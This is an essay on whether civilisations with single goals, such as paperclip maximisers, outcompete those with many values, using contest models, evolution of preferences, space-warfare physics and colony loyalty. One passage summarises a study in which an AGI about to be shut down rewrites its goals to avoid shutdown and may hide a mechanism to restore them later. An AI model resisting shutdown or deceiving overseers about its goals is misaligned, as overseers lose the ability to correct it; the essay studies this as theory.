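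A pure expander, a civilisation that wants only to survive and grow, can also be extorted because it values its own survival. It would fear a threat to its home system as much as a paperclip maximiser would fear a threat to its stockpile. A paperclip maximiser would accept its own destruction if that led to enough extra paperclips, but a pure expander has no other goal for which it would sacrifice itself. Tyler's Superman example shows that some attachments are dangerous, but it doesn't show that a civilisation without added values has no dangerous attachments.

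A civilisation might try to solve the problem by refusing all threats. Suppose a raider demands ten star systems, and carrying out the threat would use up resources worth two systems. If *p* is the chance that the target gives in, the raider expects to gain 10*p* and lose 2(1 − *p*), so the threat is worth making only if *p* is more than one in six. A raider that is certain the target will refuse therefore has nothing to gain by threatening it.

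A policy of refusing every demand made under threat works only if the raider can tell that it is genuine. Even then, the raider might carry out the threat to frighten other targets, or because it has already bound itself to punish anyone who refuses. The policy also gives no protection against an enemy that wants the metal and would attack whatever the target said. The target may do better to negotiate with such an enemy, but the policy would prevent it from accepting any demand made under threat.

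Any civilisation could adopt a policy of refusing to give in to threats, but a paperclip maximiser would probably find it easier to keep. If a raider carries out its threat, the paperclip maximiser loses some paperclips, whereas a plural-valued civilisation may have to watch people suffer, and the members who care most about the victims would want to give in. Raiders would know this and have more reason to test that civilisation's resolve. A law against extortion could help, but Forethought doubts that a law that reliably prevented such threats would be both stable and acceptable to all sides.

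### Caring more about the prize

How much each side is willing to spend also affects who wins. A simple model, named after the economist Gordon Tullock, treats a war as a contest in which each side's chance of winning is its share of the total effort. If one side makes an effort of *x* and the other makes an effort of *y*, the first side's chance is

*P* = *x* / (*x* + *y*).

Suppose that the first side values the prize at *V* and the second values it at *W*, both in units of effort. The first side expects to gain *V* × *P* − *x*. It should increase its effort until one more unit adds only one unit to its expected winnings, which happens when *Vy* / (*x* + *y*)² = 1. The same reasoning for the other side gives *Wx* / (*x* + *y*)² = 1. Together these mean that *x* / *y* = *V* / *W*, so a side that values the prize twice as much makes twice the effort. The efforts are

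*x* = *V*²*W* / (*V* + *W*)² and *y* = *VW*² / (*V* + *W*)².

If one side values the prize at 100 and the other at 50, their efforts are about 22 and 11. The side that cares more has a two-thirds chance of winning. Its expected gain after subtracting effort is about 44, and the other side's is about 6. If both valued the prize at 100, each would make an effort of 25 and have an even chance of winning.

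Two civilisations can value the same star system differently because they have different uses for the resources they would spend on winning it. Suppose the system contains 100 tonnes of metal and each unit of effort uses up one tonne. A paperclip maximiser cares only about how much metal it ends up with, so the system is worth 100 units of effort to it. A plural-valued civilisation has to take the metal it spends from hospitals and homes. If losing a tonne from these harms it twice as much as gaining a tonne elsewhere benefits it, the system is worth only 50 units of effort. The paperclip maximiser then wins two times out of three, even though its weapons are no better, because it has no hospitals or homes that need the metal.

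The paperclip maximiser's advantage is larger if it has resources that it can use only for fighting. It might have run out of metal but still have power stations, whose energy it can use only to fight for more metal. If it has 30 units of energy, it will use all of them. The plural-valued civilisation's best reply is then an effort of about 9, which gives it a 23% chance of winning instead of 33%.

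None of this helps a paperclip maximiser against a pure expander, which has no hospitals either. The advantage also depends on the goal. A civilisation that wanted one perfect paperclip would have little reason to fight for a second galaxy. A civilisation with many values may also care more than its enemy about some prizes. For example, if people defending their home planet value it at 200 and the paperclip maximiser values its metal at 100, the odds are two to one in the defenders' favour.

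The model assumes that both sides have the resources to fight and are equally good at turning effort into victory, and that the fighting doesn't damage the prize. It leaves out any third civilisation that might grow while these two exhaust themselves. Its most important omission is probably the possibility of a settlement. In the example with values of 100 and 50, the two sides use up about 33 units of effort. If each could trust the other to keep to an agreement, they could divide the star system two to one without fighting. The paperclip maximiser would then gain 67 instead of 44, and the other side would gain 17 instead of 6.

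### Attack and defence between the stars

The basic contest gives the defender no advantage. Suppose instead that each unit of defensive effort counts for ten units of attack. If the attacker still values the prize at 100 and the defender at 50, the attacker's chance of winning falls from two in three to one in six. The attacker puts in effort worth about 14 for expected winnings of about 17, so it can expect to gain less than 3. Almost any further loss would make the attack not worth starting. The figure of ten is arbitrary, but the example shows how a strong defence could protect a civilisation that is weaker or cares less about the prize.

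Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* argues that where defending takes far fewer resources than attacking, even fairly weak groups can keep their territory, so whoever first settles a star system might hold it indefinitely. In the past, castles and trenches favoured defenders only until someone found a way to overcome them. If a civilisation had already discovered every useful technology, rivals could not surprise it with a new way to attack.

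There are physical reasons to expect that defence has the advantage over very long distances. Wiblin, a podcast host, described them in 2026, drawing on an essay by the AI researcher Beren Millidge. Wiblin considered a war between two advanced civilisations in neighbouring galaxies, 2.5 million light years apart, each using all the energy of its galaxy. They could attack each other with lasers, missiles or invasion fleets.

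Lasers give no warning, because nothing travels faster than light. If a civilisation could combine the power of its stars into one beam of 10³⁵ watts, the beam would take about a thousandth of a second to deliver enough energy to blow the Earth apart. But the attacker sees its target as it was 2.5 million years ago, and the beam takes another 2.5 million years to arrive. The beam could hit a star, whose path is predictable, but it would almost certainly miss a habitat that had been changing course at random for five million years.

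A missile can steer towards a moving target, but its launch gives warning. At 90% of the speed of light, it would arrive more than 250,000 years after the light from its launch. The defender can use a laser to blind its sensors and push it slightly off course, so that it flies past into empty space. This takes far less energy than launching the missile did. Invasion fleets have to slow down before they arrive, which would make them visible for thousands of years. They would then have to fight an enemy with all its industry close by.

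Wiblin concludes that a conqueror would almost certainly use more resources than it gained. Even a paperclip maximiser would end up with fewer paperclips by invading its neighbours than by defending its own galaxy and turning it into paperclips. If so, civilisations could hold separate galaxies for billions of years, even next to stronger rivals. The earlier race for territory would also matter more, because nobody could take much from anyone else afterwards.

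This protection depends on being prepared. According to Wiblin, the safest arrangement is to take the hydrogen out of stars and spread it among billions of habitats that move unpredictably. A paperclip maximiser or a pure expander would object only to losing some efficiency. A plural-valued civilisation might not want to leave its planets, which are easy targets. Young civilisations are vulnerable whatever their goals, since they still live on one or a few planets. Wiblin also makes an exception for attackers that want to destroy an enemy for its own sake, though he thinks they could often get what they want more easily by negotiating.

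This argument depends largely on distance, and rivals may be much closer than the next galaxy. For a target four light years away, a laser's aim would be out of date by eight years instead of five million. A missile at 90% of the speed of light would arrive only about five months after the light from its launch. A civilisation could therefore be safe from distant aliens but still in danger from a breakaway colony at a nearby star.

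Attackers may already have the advantage near Earth. Goodman argues in *Offensive Dominance in Space* that advances in weapons, in moving and supplying spacecraft, and in tracking objects favour the attacker. But he is writing about present-day military competition, in which the distances are tiny and most satellites follow predictable orbits. His argument is consistent with Wiblin's and with the idea that defenders gain from distance.

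The reader of Carlsmith's talk who put the chance of a defender's advantage at about 80% reasoned that whoever reaches resources first can protect them with a small fraction of what they hold, because an attacker has to send so much so far. The reader's main doubt was that the most efficient large structures might be too slow to dodge an attack, and a civilisation that had to give them up for safety would lose a lot. *Is space warfare really defense-dominant?*, an unsigned physics critique, claims that Millidge made a very large error about how tightly lasers can be focused, though it says his conclusion may still hold. If a beam spreads out more than he assumed, the attacker's best weapon is weaker.

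Carlsmith was surprised by how confident people were that defenders have the advantage. If they are wrong, he expects arms races, and he thinks a locust would refuse to end one because it would enjoy building weapons. This is true only of an expander that values weapons for their own sake, because one that wanted territory would gain from an agreement to build fewer weapons.

The reader who gave the 80% figure also mentioned vacuum decay, a hypothetical change in the state of empty space that would spread outwards and destroy everything it reached. If it can be triggered deliberately, an agent with few resources could destroy everything unless someone policed the whole of space. Neither a paperclip maximiser nor a civilisation that wanted to survive would have much reason to do this, but either could threaten to. The size of the victim's army would then matter much less.

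### Strength that runs in circles

A claim that one kind of civilisation is stronger than another may hold only for that pair. Carlsmith doubts that competitiveness is a single scale. He says a shark beats a gorilla in the water but loses to it on land. There could also be a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A.

For example, suppose three civilisations each divide six units of effort between speed, weapons and shelter, and one beats another in war if it puts more effort into two of the three.

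| Civilisation | Speed | Weapons | Shelter |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| C | 2 | 1 | 3 |

B beats A on weapons and shelter, C beats B on speed and shelter, and A beats C on speed and weapons. All three have the same total strength, but each loses to one of the others.

Goals could influence these choices. A pure expander in a hurry might divide its effort as A does, and a plural-valued civilisation that protects fragile people might divide it as C does. The expander would then beat the plural-valued civilisation but lose to a paperclip maximiser that chose B's division. Tyler's claim that almost any departure from nature's utility function is a weakness needs a ranking with the pure expander at the top, but this example has no ranking. The final winner depends on the order of the fights, since B beats A and then loses to C if A and B fight first, while C beats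 B and then loses to A if B and C do.

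## Can extra values make a civilisation stronger?

A civilisation that wants only resources is easy to predict, and a rival can exploit this. Suppose a raider can seize a mining station worth 10 units of metal. A punitive strike would destroy 30 units of the raider's property, but it would use up 15 units of the victim's own and would not bring the station back. A victim that wants only resources would therefore gain nothing by striking, and the raider, knowing this, takes the station. A civilisation that enjoys revenge enough to use 15 units on it would strike, so a raider that knows this stays away, and the civilisation keeps its station without using up the 15 units.

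Bostrom's point that an agent may win partners by valuing its commitments for their own sake has the same basis. If a pure expander offered a neighbour two star systems next century in return for help in a war today, the neighbour would not believe it, because the expander would gain by keeping the systems once the war was over. Heifetz, Shannon and Spiegel (2007), in *What to maximize if you must*, trace this idea to the economist Thomas Schelling's discussion of the value of commitment and to Robert Frank's argument that emotions can be useful because they commit people to a course of action.

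A paperclip maximiser has the same weakness as the pure expander, because it makes no paperclips by retaliating pointlessly or by keeping a promise after it has received the help it needed. Both civilisations could retaliate or keep promises to build a reputation, but this works only if others are watching and there will be more encounters. A civilisation with plural values has the advantage here if those values happen to include revenge or honour.

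### A taste for large claims

An extra value can also pay when nobody makes a threat or a promise. Suppose two civilisations mine the same belt of asteroids, and each decides how much of it to claim. The price of a unit, meaning what it is worth to its owner, is *a* minus the total that both sides claim, because crowding makes every claim harder to work. If one side claims *x* and the other claims *y*, the first side earns

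(*a* − *x* − *y*) × *x*.

A side that wants only resources does best to claim (*a* − *y*) / 2 when its rival claims *y*. If both sides do this, each claims *a*/3 and earns *a*²/9. With *a* = 12, each claims 4 units worth 4 apiece and earns 16.

Now suppose one side values large claims for their own sake, and treats each unit as worth *a*/4 more than its price. Whatever its rival claims, it claims *a*/8 more than a plain maximiser would. The rival knows this and claims less. The first side ends up with *a*/2 and the rival with *a*/4. The price falls to *a*/4, so the first side earns *a*²/8, which is more than the *a*²/9 it would have earned if it cared only about earnings.

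With *a* = 12, a bonus is the extra worth that a side feels each unit has:

| Tastes | First side claims | Rival claims | First side earns | Rival earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither has a bonus | 4 | 4 | 16 | 16 |
| First side has a bonus of 3, and the rival knows | 6 | 3 | 18 | 9 |
| First side has a bonus of 3, and the rival doesn't know | 5.5 | 4 | 13.75 | 10 |
| First side has a bonus of 6, and the rival knows | 8 | 2 | 16 | 4 |
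| First side feels guilty (a bonus of −3), and the rival knows | 2 | 5 | 10 | 25 |
| Both have a bonus of 3, and both know | 5 | 5 | 10 | 10 |

A love of claims helps a side only if the love is moderate and the rival knows about it. The benefit disappears at a bonus of 6, and at higher bonuses the side does worse than a plain maximiser. Guilt about taking too much hurts a side, because the rival takes whatever that side leaves.

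The advantage also shrinks if the rival develops the same taste. If the side with the larger earnings always spreads, both bonuses settle at *a*/5. Each side then claims 4.8 and earns about 11.5, compared with the 16 that two plain maximisers each earn. A side that gave up its bonus while the other kept it would earn even less.

A similar taste can help both sides in a joint project. Suppose two neighbours build a shared shield. Each section a side builds is worth 12, plus half the number its neighbour builds, minus the number it builds itself. Two plain maximisers build 8 sections each and earn 64 each. If one of them enjoys building and values each section at 1.5 more than it is worth, it builds 8.8 and its neighbour responds by building 8.2. The enthusiast then earns slightly more, about 64.2, and its neighbour earns about 67.2.

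### Why plain maximisers rarely take over

Heifetz and colleagues prove that these examples are typical. In their model, each of two players chooses an action from a continuous range and receives a real payoff, such as resources, that depends smoothly on both actions. A player may act on a distorted version of its payoff. The distortion, called a disposition, has a degree that can be positive, negative or zero. A player with a degree of zero maximises its real payoff.

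For almost every combination of payoffs and dispositions, having the disposition to some nonzero degree raises a player's real payoff against an undistorted opponent. So if types with higher real payoffs spread at the expense of the rest, the population will not end up consisting only of plain maximisers. "Almost every" here means, roughly, that a combination picked at random would have no chance of being an exception.

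A small distortion does a player almost no direct harm, but the rival's response to it can bring the player a much larger gain. In the asteroid belt, a bonus of 0.1 raises a side's claim from 4 to about 4.07. If the rival still claimed 4, the side would lose about 0.004, because a small departure from the best claim hardly changes the payoff. But the rival lowers its claim by about 0.03, and the side gains about 0.14 as a result.

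The theorem applies when players know each other's dispositions and settle into an equilibrium in which neither player's choice is random or at the limit of its range. If the only choices are war and peace, a slight taste for war may change nobody's decision, and Heifetz and colleagues note that players with small dispositions may then do exactly as well as those with none. They do not claim that distorted players end up richer as a group, and the asteroid belt example shows that such players can end up poorer.

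Under these conditions, Tyler is wrong that nearly any departure from nature's utility function is a weakness. A pure expander surrounded by plain maximisers would lose ground to a neighbour with the right extra value.

It might avoid this by putting somebody else in charge. Heifetz and colleagues point out that their theorem also applies to delegates, so in almost every such game a player gains by hiring one whose preferences differ from its own. In a business example from Alger and Weibull's *Homo Moralis* (2013), firms compete over how much to produce and know each other's managers' contracts, and a firm makes more profit if it rewards its manager for sales as well as profits. A pure expander could appoint a governor who loves large claims to run its side of the asteroid belt. It would keep its own final goal, but it would have to be sure that the governor stayed loyal.

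### What rivals can see

Plain maximisers do much better when preferences are hidden. In the asteroid belt, a hidden preference for large claims reduced earnings from 16 to 13.75, because the rival had no reason to retreat. Ok and Vega-Redondo (2001) studied selection under this condition in *On the Evolution of Individualistic Preferences*. In the working-paper version, they report that plain maximisers are globally stable in a large set of environments, so selection leads back to them from other mixtures of preferences.

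In *Evolution of Preferences*, Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya (2007) reached a similar result for players paired at random. If preferences are hidden, a stable outcome must be a Nash equilibrium, in which neither side could increase its real payoff by changing only its own action. In the asteroid belt, this means each side claims 4.

Dekel and colleagues find that if preferences are visible, a stable outcome must be efficient. In the asteroid example, this means each side claims 3 and earns 18. Visible preferences drove both sides down to 11.5 in the earlier result, but that model only let a newcomer love claims more or less. Dekel and colleagues allow any preference, so a newcomer might claim 3 when it meets its own kind and act like everybody else when it meets others. It would do as well as the rest against strangers and better among its own kind, so it would spread.

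Most civilisations would presumably know something about each other's values but not everything. Dekel and colleagues found that some equilibria of plain maximisers can break down if players occasionally get a signal that fully reveals the other side's preferences, even very rarely. Pardo (2017), in *A note on "Evolution of Preferences"*, showed that these equilibria survive if the signals are almost uninformative, however often they arrive. One complete inspection of a rival's source code could therefore matter more than centuries of watching its ships. In a game like the asteroid belt example, Heifetz and colleagues found that the bonuses did not die out even when each side saw the other's bonus with an error of limited size.

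Alger and Weibull found another way for extra values to survive, even when preferences are completely hidden. Players must meet their own type more often than they would by chance. Alger and Weibull measure this as the chance that a player of a given type meets another of that type, minus the chance that a player of a different type meets one. The result is zero if players meet at random and one half for siblings. Selection then favours players who give a weight equal to this number to doing what would be best if everyone did it, and the remaining weight to their own payoff.

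Players who meet at random in the asteroid belt would claim 4. If they gave doing the right thing a weight of one half, they would claim about 3.4 and earn about 17.6. So a civilisation whose colonies dealt mostly with each other could gain from a moral value that no outsider could see. The same value would be a disadvantage against aliens it met at random.

### Spite between two rivals

Selection can also favour a taste for harming others. In the contest model, two sides that each value a prize at *V* both make an effort of *V*/4 and expect to gain *V*/4. But if only two civilisations exist and the one with more resources eventually takes over, each may care more about being ahead than about how much it has. The gap between their gains is

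(*x* − *y*) × (*V* / (*x* + *y*) − 1).

The side that makes the larger effort therefore comes out ahead as long as the total effort is less than the prize. Each side has a reason to make slightly more effort than the other until both reach *V*/2. This effort is evolutionarily stable, meaning that a side that makes any other effort against it ends up behind. *Evolutionary equilibrium in Tullock contests* (Hehenkamp, Leininger and Possajennikov, 2003) shows that such stable behaviour exists and differs from the ordinary equilibrium. In some contests, total effort may even exceed the value of the prize.

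Suppose a spiteful side and an ordinary side compete for a prize of 100, with the spiteful side making an effort of 50 and the ordinary side an effort of 25. The spiteful side wins two times out of three and expects to gain about 17, while the ordinary side expects to gain about 8. The spiteful side does better than its rival, but both do worse than two ordinary sides would, since those would expect to gain 25 each. Two spiteful sides would expect to gain nothing.

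Spite is much less useful when there are many rivals, because weakening one also helps all the others. With ten contestants and a prize of 100, the ordinary effort is 9 each and the evolutionarily stable effort is 10. A spiteful civilisation might therefore beat its only neighbour and then lose to a third that had saved its strength. *Altruism and Spite in Tullock Contest* (Milchtaich and Zahojay, 2023) shows that two contestants can only lose by being spiteful towards each other and can only gain by caring about each other. If two contestants competing for the same prize each valued the other's gains half as much as their own, each would make an effort of 12.5 and gain 37.5.

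The even contest is also one of the rare exceptions to the theorem of Heifetz and colleagues. If one side raises its effort slightly above 25, the other's best reply hardly changes, so the first side can't gain by making its rival back down. Commitment helps once one side values the prize more. With values of 100 and 50, the two sides expect to gain about 44 and 6 without commitment. If the side with the higher value commits to an effort of 50, its rival does best to give up, and the committed side gains 50.

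The weaker side should instead commit to less effort. If it commits to 6.25 rather than 11, its rival cuts its own effort from 22 to about 19, and the weaker side's gain rises to 6.25 and its rival's to about 56. So a visible reluctance to fight can help the weaker side, just as a visible love of fighting can help the keener one.

### Rewriting one's own goals

A civilisation that lacks a useful value might be able to adopt it. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, argue that an artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine able to reason about almost anything, may have good reasons to change what it wants. They imagine a paperclip maximiser whose programmers are about to switch it off. It could promise to look after them, but they would expect it to break the promise as soon as it could safely do so.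 So it changes its utility function to give equal weight to paperclips and what the programmers want. The programmers let it run, and it expects to make more paperclips than if it had not changed.

In the story, the machine later comes to care about the rest of humanity, because people outside its circle of concern would have reason to fear it. It also makes itself intensely averse to giving in to blackmail and shows potential blackmailers that the change is real. After spreading to other galaxies, it joins coalitions against other superintelligences.

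In the contest model, a civilisation might gain by changing its goal to form a coalition. A paperclip maximiser and a staple maximiser that fight over 100 units of metal each expect to gain 25 units. If both instead adopt the goal of using half the metal for paperclips and half for staples, each gets 50 units for its original purpose.

Miller and colleagues give three conditions for such a change. The agent must expect the change to advance its original goals, it must care how others treat it, and others must be able to see at least part of its utility function. An agent far more powerful than everyone around it has no reason to change. An agent with a few strong neighbours will probably make some changes. Among many equals, where doing slightly worse than the others is usually fatal, agents might give up nearly everything they originally wanted. They would converge on almost the same utility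 function, one that wins favourable treatment from others.

They accept that the orthogonality thesis holds in some environments but deny that it holds in all, because a more intelligent agent among rivals would see more reasons to change its goals. The paperclip maximiser might therefore survive a hard competition with only a small part of its original goal left. By its own standard, that could still be a success if the alternative was no paperclips at all.

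Suppose a pure expander rewrites itself in this way. If it would drop its new love of honour as soon as betrayal brought more growth, the change is only a pretence, and a rival that can read its code won't trust it. If it would keep its word even when this permanently reduced its growth, it now has a final goal besides survival and growth, so it is no longer a pure expander, even though its earlier goal gave it a reason to change. Someone who predicts that selection favours whatever spreads best could accept this, but could not also claim that the winner will value only its own growth.

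The ability to change goals also makes every change less convincing. A machine that adopted honour this year might drop it next year, and Miller and colleagues imagine it hiding a mechanism that would later restore its old goals. In their story, even the machine is unsure whether it has hidden such a mechanism, and it uses considerable computing power to look for one.

Binding contracts would make much of this unnecessary. If a pure expander could gain 20 units by breaking a treaty but would lose a 30-unit deposit, it would keep the treaty for purely selfish reasons. Its neighbour could then trust it whatever its values were, even if it were a paperclip maximiser.

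But somebody has to hold the deposit and stop either side from seizing it, and between star systems there may be no court strong enough to do this. The two sides could build a machine to guard the deposit, but it would have to enforce the treaty despite bribes and threats. In effect, they would have put the love of honour into the machine instead of into themselves. Contracts also have to define a breach, whereas an ally with the right values might help in a situation that nobody foresaw. Extra values are therefore most useful where rivals can inspect each other's goals but can't enforce agreements.

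### Costly demands in American communes

Extra values may also help to hold a group together, and some evidence for this comes from human groups. Many religious groups forbid ordinary pleasures or require long rituals that produce nothing. Economists and anthropologists have suggested that such demands keep out free riders, people who enjoy the benefits of a group without doing their share. Suppose membership is worth 10 to someone who is committed and 4 to someone who plans to do little work. If a demand lowers the value of membership by 6 for everyone, the free rider has no reason to join, but the committed member still gains 4. The members who remain can trust each other more, even though the demand might look arbitrary.

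Sosis and Bressler (2003), in *Cooperation and Commune Longevity*, tested this on 83 communes in the nineteenth-century United States. Communes are a good test because they fail unless their members work for the common good. Sosis and Bressler collected historical records of the constraints and rituals each commune imposed and compared them with how long it lasted. Religious communes that demanded more tended to last longer, but they found no such pattern among secular communes.

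Earlier studies had also found that religious communes last longer than secular ones. In one sample of 143 communes from 1776 to 1900, 63% of the religious communes survived for ten years, compared with 17% of the secular ones. *Where Have All the Communes Gone?* (Bader, Mencken and Parker, 2006) reports these numbers and criticises most of the earlier work for comparing only two variables at a time. If religious communes were also larger or more likely to own their land, the effects of these advantages would look like effects of religion in a simple comparison.

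Bader and colleagues used directories from 1995 and 2000 to study the survival of 454 modern American communes. After they accounted for other differences, religion had no significant direct effect on survival. Survival depended on a commune's size, its age and whether it owned its land. The analysis also included two direct costs of membership, a joining fee and income sharing, but they did not report either as a significant influence.

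This weakens the case that burdensome demands help communes last, but doesn't refute it. Bader and colleagues recorded whether a commune was religious rather than counting its taboos and rituals, and they looked at survival over only five years. Their directories also left out some of the most demanding communities, including traditional monasteries and the colonies of the Hutterites, a strict Christian group that shares property. But we can't tell from the older records whether demands caused communes to last, because a commune whose members were already loyal could ask more of them without driving them away.

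If the result for religious communes is sound, what members believe seems to matter as well as how much they sacrifice. One explanation, which Bader and colleagues take from the sociologists Stark and Bainbridge, is that religious members expect their main reward after death, so a disappointing life in the commune doesn't prove them wrong. Members of a secular commune expect to benefit during their lives, and may leave if they don't. A requirement to make a thousand paperclips by hand would take a lot of effort and be easy to check, but it might do little to hold together a group that saw no point in paperclips.

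The comparison with a civilisation of machines is also limited. Human groups need demanding tests because nobody can look inside a new member's mind. A paperclip maximiser that could inspect its own copies directly would need them less.

### Helpful values and arbitrary ones

Heifetz and colleagues found that some degree of almost any kind of distortion can help, but that degree may be negative. Their result therefore doesn't show that a love of paperclips is as good as any other distortion. In the asteroid belt example, a bonus between 0 and 6 is an advantage, while a larger bonus or any amount of guilt is a handicap. A civilisation that acquired its values by accident might have too much of a useful value, or the opposite of it.

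The same bias can help in one situation and hurt in another. *Overconfidence in Tullock Contests* (Santos-Pinto and Sekeris, 2025) studies contestants who overestimate how much their efforts matter. An increase in overconfidence makes everyone fight harder when overconfidence is low relative to the number of players, but less hard when it is high. A bias that helps a civilisation compete with one neighbour might therefore hurt it once there are several.

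The goal of making paperclips is unlikely to help or hurt a civilisation much. A patient paperclip maximiser wants as much metal as it can get, so it claims 4 in the asteroid belt, as a pure expander does, and its rival has no reason to retreat. To gain an advantage, a civilisation would need a goal that changed what it did while others were watching. A civilisation whose only goal was to own half of this particular belt would claim 6, and its rival would retreat to 3. But it would be easy to beat everywhere else, because it would want nothing there.

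A civilisation with many values is more likely to have some that help it, such as honour or a taste for revenge, but also some that hurt it, such as guilt about taking too much, and it can't easily keep only the helpful ones. A pure expander or a paperclip maximiser that can rewrite its goals could adopt just those. It would then have to convince its neighbours that the change was permanent, whereas a civilisation that had kept its promises for a thousand years before meeting them might need only to show them its records.

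## Would the parts of a single-goal civilisation have reason to rebel?

A civilisation that fills a galaxy can't run it from one place. The Milky Way is about 100,000 light years wide, so a message from one edge to the other and its reply take 200,000 years. A colony under attack from a star four light years away may have only five months' warning, and news would reach a capital on the far side of the galaxy tens of thousands of years after the attack had ended. Even with a year's warning, a colony could get orders in time only from a decision-maker within half a light year. The galaxy has at least 100 billion stars, and those in our part of it are several light years apart, so each inhabited system would need at least one mind that could act alone.

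Delays in communication and travel also protect rebels. If a colony 50,000 light years away revolted, the capital would find out after 50,000 years, and its fleet would need at least as long again to arrive. Neighbouring colonies could act sooner, but only if they stayed loyal. The civilisation therefore depends mostly on its parts having no wish to rebel.

In 2026, a writer on computer system design argued that a paperclip maximiser would have to fill space with intelligent individuals. A heap of paperclips can't notice or respond to danger. A competent maximiser knows that it will meet threats it has not foreseen, so it should turn some of its metal into flexible minds and put them close to where trouble may start, much as trading firms pay to keep their computers near a stock exchange. The writer gave the example of a swarm of tiny robots that spreads through space unnoticed and attacks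 at a signal. Different regions would have different dangers, and a mind that specialised in its own region could make routine decisions using fewer resources. The writer therefore expected the minds to become quite different from each other even if they all wanted paperclips.

The writer found this encouraging, since some people hope to see the universe full of diverse intelligence. Readers were less sure, and pointed out that the minds might feel nothing, or might live in constant torment if that produced paperclips faster. One reader also raised a problem for the maximiser, which would have to make all these minds want paperclips and keep wanting them in circumstances nobody expected. The writer answered that many different starting goals would fill the universe with individuals, so people could worry less about specifying a goal exactly. This may reassure someone who cares about individuals,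 but the maximiser would still have failed if its colonies wanted something other than paperclips.

### Shared goals and self-centred goals

Suppose a colony can seize a neighbour's mines. The neighbour would lose 30 tonnes of metal, but the colony would gain only 10, because the fighting would destroy the rest. If both colonies want as many paperclips as possible, wherever they are and whoever makes them, the colony will leave the mines alone, since an attack would leave 20 fewer tonnes of metal to make them from. If each colony wants only its own growth, it will attack whenever it expects to get away with it.

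Tyler's ranking may reverse inside a civilisation, because the parts of a paperclip maximiser share a goal, while the parts of a pure expander may each want to grow at the others' expense. Tyler conceded that a civilisation with an arbitrary goal might be safe from rebellion, but his argument doesn't show that the agents he called healthy would be equally safe.

Whether the parts of a pure expander would rebel depends on exactly what each part wants. If every part wants the whole civilisation to grow, whichever part does the growing, they share a goal, just as the paperclip makers do. Tyler's healthy machines value their own genes, so exact copies could also share a goal until accidental changes made their genes differ. Paperclip makers would fight over metal if each wanted to make as many paperclips as possible itself. The risk of revolt comes from goals that refer to their owner, and a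 survival goal is much more likely to be of this kind than a paperclip goal.

A machine that wants paperclips gains an ally when it copies itself, because the copy wants paperclips too. But if a machine wants its own survival, its copy will want to preserve itself rather than the original, so the machine has created a rival with all of its skills unless it gives the copy a different goal.

Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, explains why even a self-centred founder would want its descendants to care about each other. If A creates B and C and cares equally about them, A will usually get more of what it wants if B and C care equally about each other. In the example of the mines, B would gain 10 tonnes by attacking C, but A's descendants would lose 20 tonnes between them. A pure expander that made its descendants care about each other could be as united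 as a paperclip maximiser, though it would have one more step to get right.

### Quarrels between loyal colonies

Colonies that share a goal can still disagree about how to reach it. Suppose the capital orders a colony to send all its metal to the northern frontier, but the order takes 40,000 years to arrive, and by then the colony can see an enemy fleet coming from the south. The colony disobeys because it wants more paperclips, and the capital would probably approve if it knew about the fleet.

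Colonies may also disagree about when to stop growing and start making paperclips. A colony that fears it will soon be destroyed should start early, while a neighbour that feels safe should wait. Each believes the other is wasting paperclips. If the impatient colony expects its neighbour to lose 50 tonnes of metal by waiting, and a quick war would destroy only 30, it will attack to save the other 20. A shared goal makes war less likely, because each colony counts the other's losses as its own, but it doesn't rule war out.

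Two copies that reason in the same way and want the same thing should usually agree once they have the same evidence. Neighbouring colonies are best placed to fight, but they can also settle their differences soonest, because they can exchange evidence within a few years. Colonies on opposite sides of the galaxy may disagree for 100,000 years, but an attack would take at least that long to arrive.

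Distrust is harder to overcome, because a colony that had secretly stopped wanting paperclips would send the same friendly messages as a loyal one. Suppose a disloyal neighbour will destroy 100 tonnes of a colony's metal unless the colony strikes first, and striking first uses up 20 tonnes. The colony should strike if it thinks the chance of disloyalty is more than one in five. A loyal neighbour that knows the colony is suspicious then has a reason to strike before the colony does. Two colonies that both want paperclips could destroy each other this way.

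A civilisation can also create quarrels by giving its parts simpler goals for convenience. A mining robot doesn't need to understand the long-term future of paperclips, and it may use fewer resources if it wants only to dig up as much metal as possible. But metal is then its final goal, so it may resist when the civilisation needs the metal for a power station or wants the mine to close. The founder could reduce this risk by keeping such machines too weak to resist, but it couldn't do this with a mind that has to defend a star system alone.

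### Building successors that keep the goal

A paperclip maximiser that had to make its colonies want paperclips would face the same alignment problem as its human makers. It would have one large advantage over them, though. It could copy itself exactly, so it wouldn't have to write its goal down or explain what counts as a paperclip.

But the civilisation may not want to use only exact copies. Colonies need different skills in different places, and a civilisation competing with rivals has reason to build better minds. Each new design might get the goal wrong. For example, a successor might learn to want whatever looked like a paperclip to its sensors, and the difference might not show until it could alter the sensors. If each redesign has a 1% chance of losing the goal, a line of colonies has only a 37% chance of still wanting paperclips after 100 redesigns. The founder could test a few designs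 thoroughly and then copy those, but its colonies would adapt less well to local conditions.

The same reader asked the writer whether the argument assumed that a founder could pass on only the goal evolution favours. That assumption, if true, would support Tyler's conclusion, since every paperclip civilisation would eventually become a pure expander. But the reader offered it only as a possible interpretation, and the difficulty of building a loyal successor doesn't show that building one is impossible.

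### Copies that would die for each other

Shulman's essay is about whole brain emulations, computer programs that imitate particular human brains closely enough to do the same work. Anyone with the hardware could copy an emulation the way people copy files. Shulman calls a group of related emulations a superorganism if its members are ready to sacrifice themselves for their shared aims. He argues that such groups would have large advantages over emulations that each wanted to survive.

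A superorganism's simplest advantage is that it can always use workers at their best. It saves a copy of a worker who is rested and interested in the task, runs that copy for an hour, deletes it and starts again from the saved version. Shulman thinks this might multiply output severalfold on short tasks. A self-concerned emulation would try to escape before the hour was up, but a member of a superorganism would accept deletion, perhaps because it saw this as no worse than forgetting an evening, or because it cared more about the group's aims than about its own life.

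The group could also improve its workers by experiment. It could teach a million copies in different ways, keep the ones that learned most and delete the rest. It could test their loyalty in staged situations and inspect their software. Experience might gradually change a copy's goals, so the group would replace each copy with a fresh one before this happened.

In a competitive market, a modest advantage could be decisive. Suppose an emulation's work earns just enough to rent the computer it runs on, say 10 units a day. If a superorganism gets work worth 12 units from the same computer, it can offer 11 units in rent. Self-concerned emulations then can't afford to run. Shulman thinks superorganisms could easily dominate an unregulated market, and that countries that banned them might fall behind countries that didn't.

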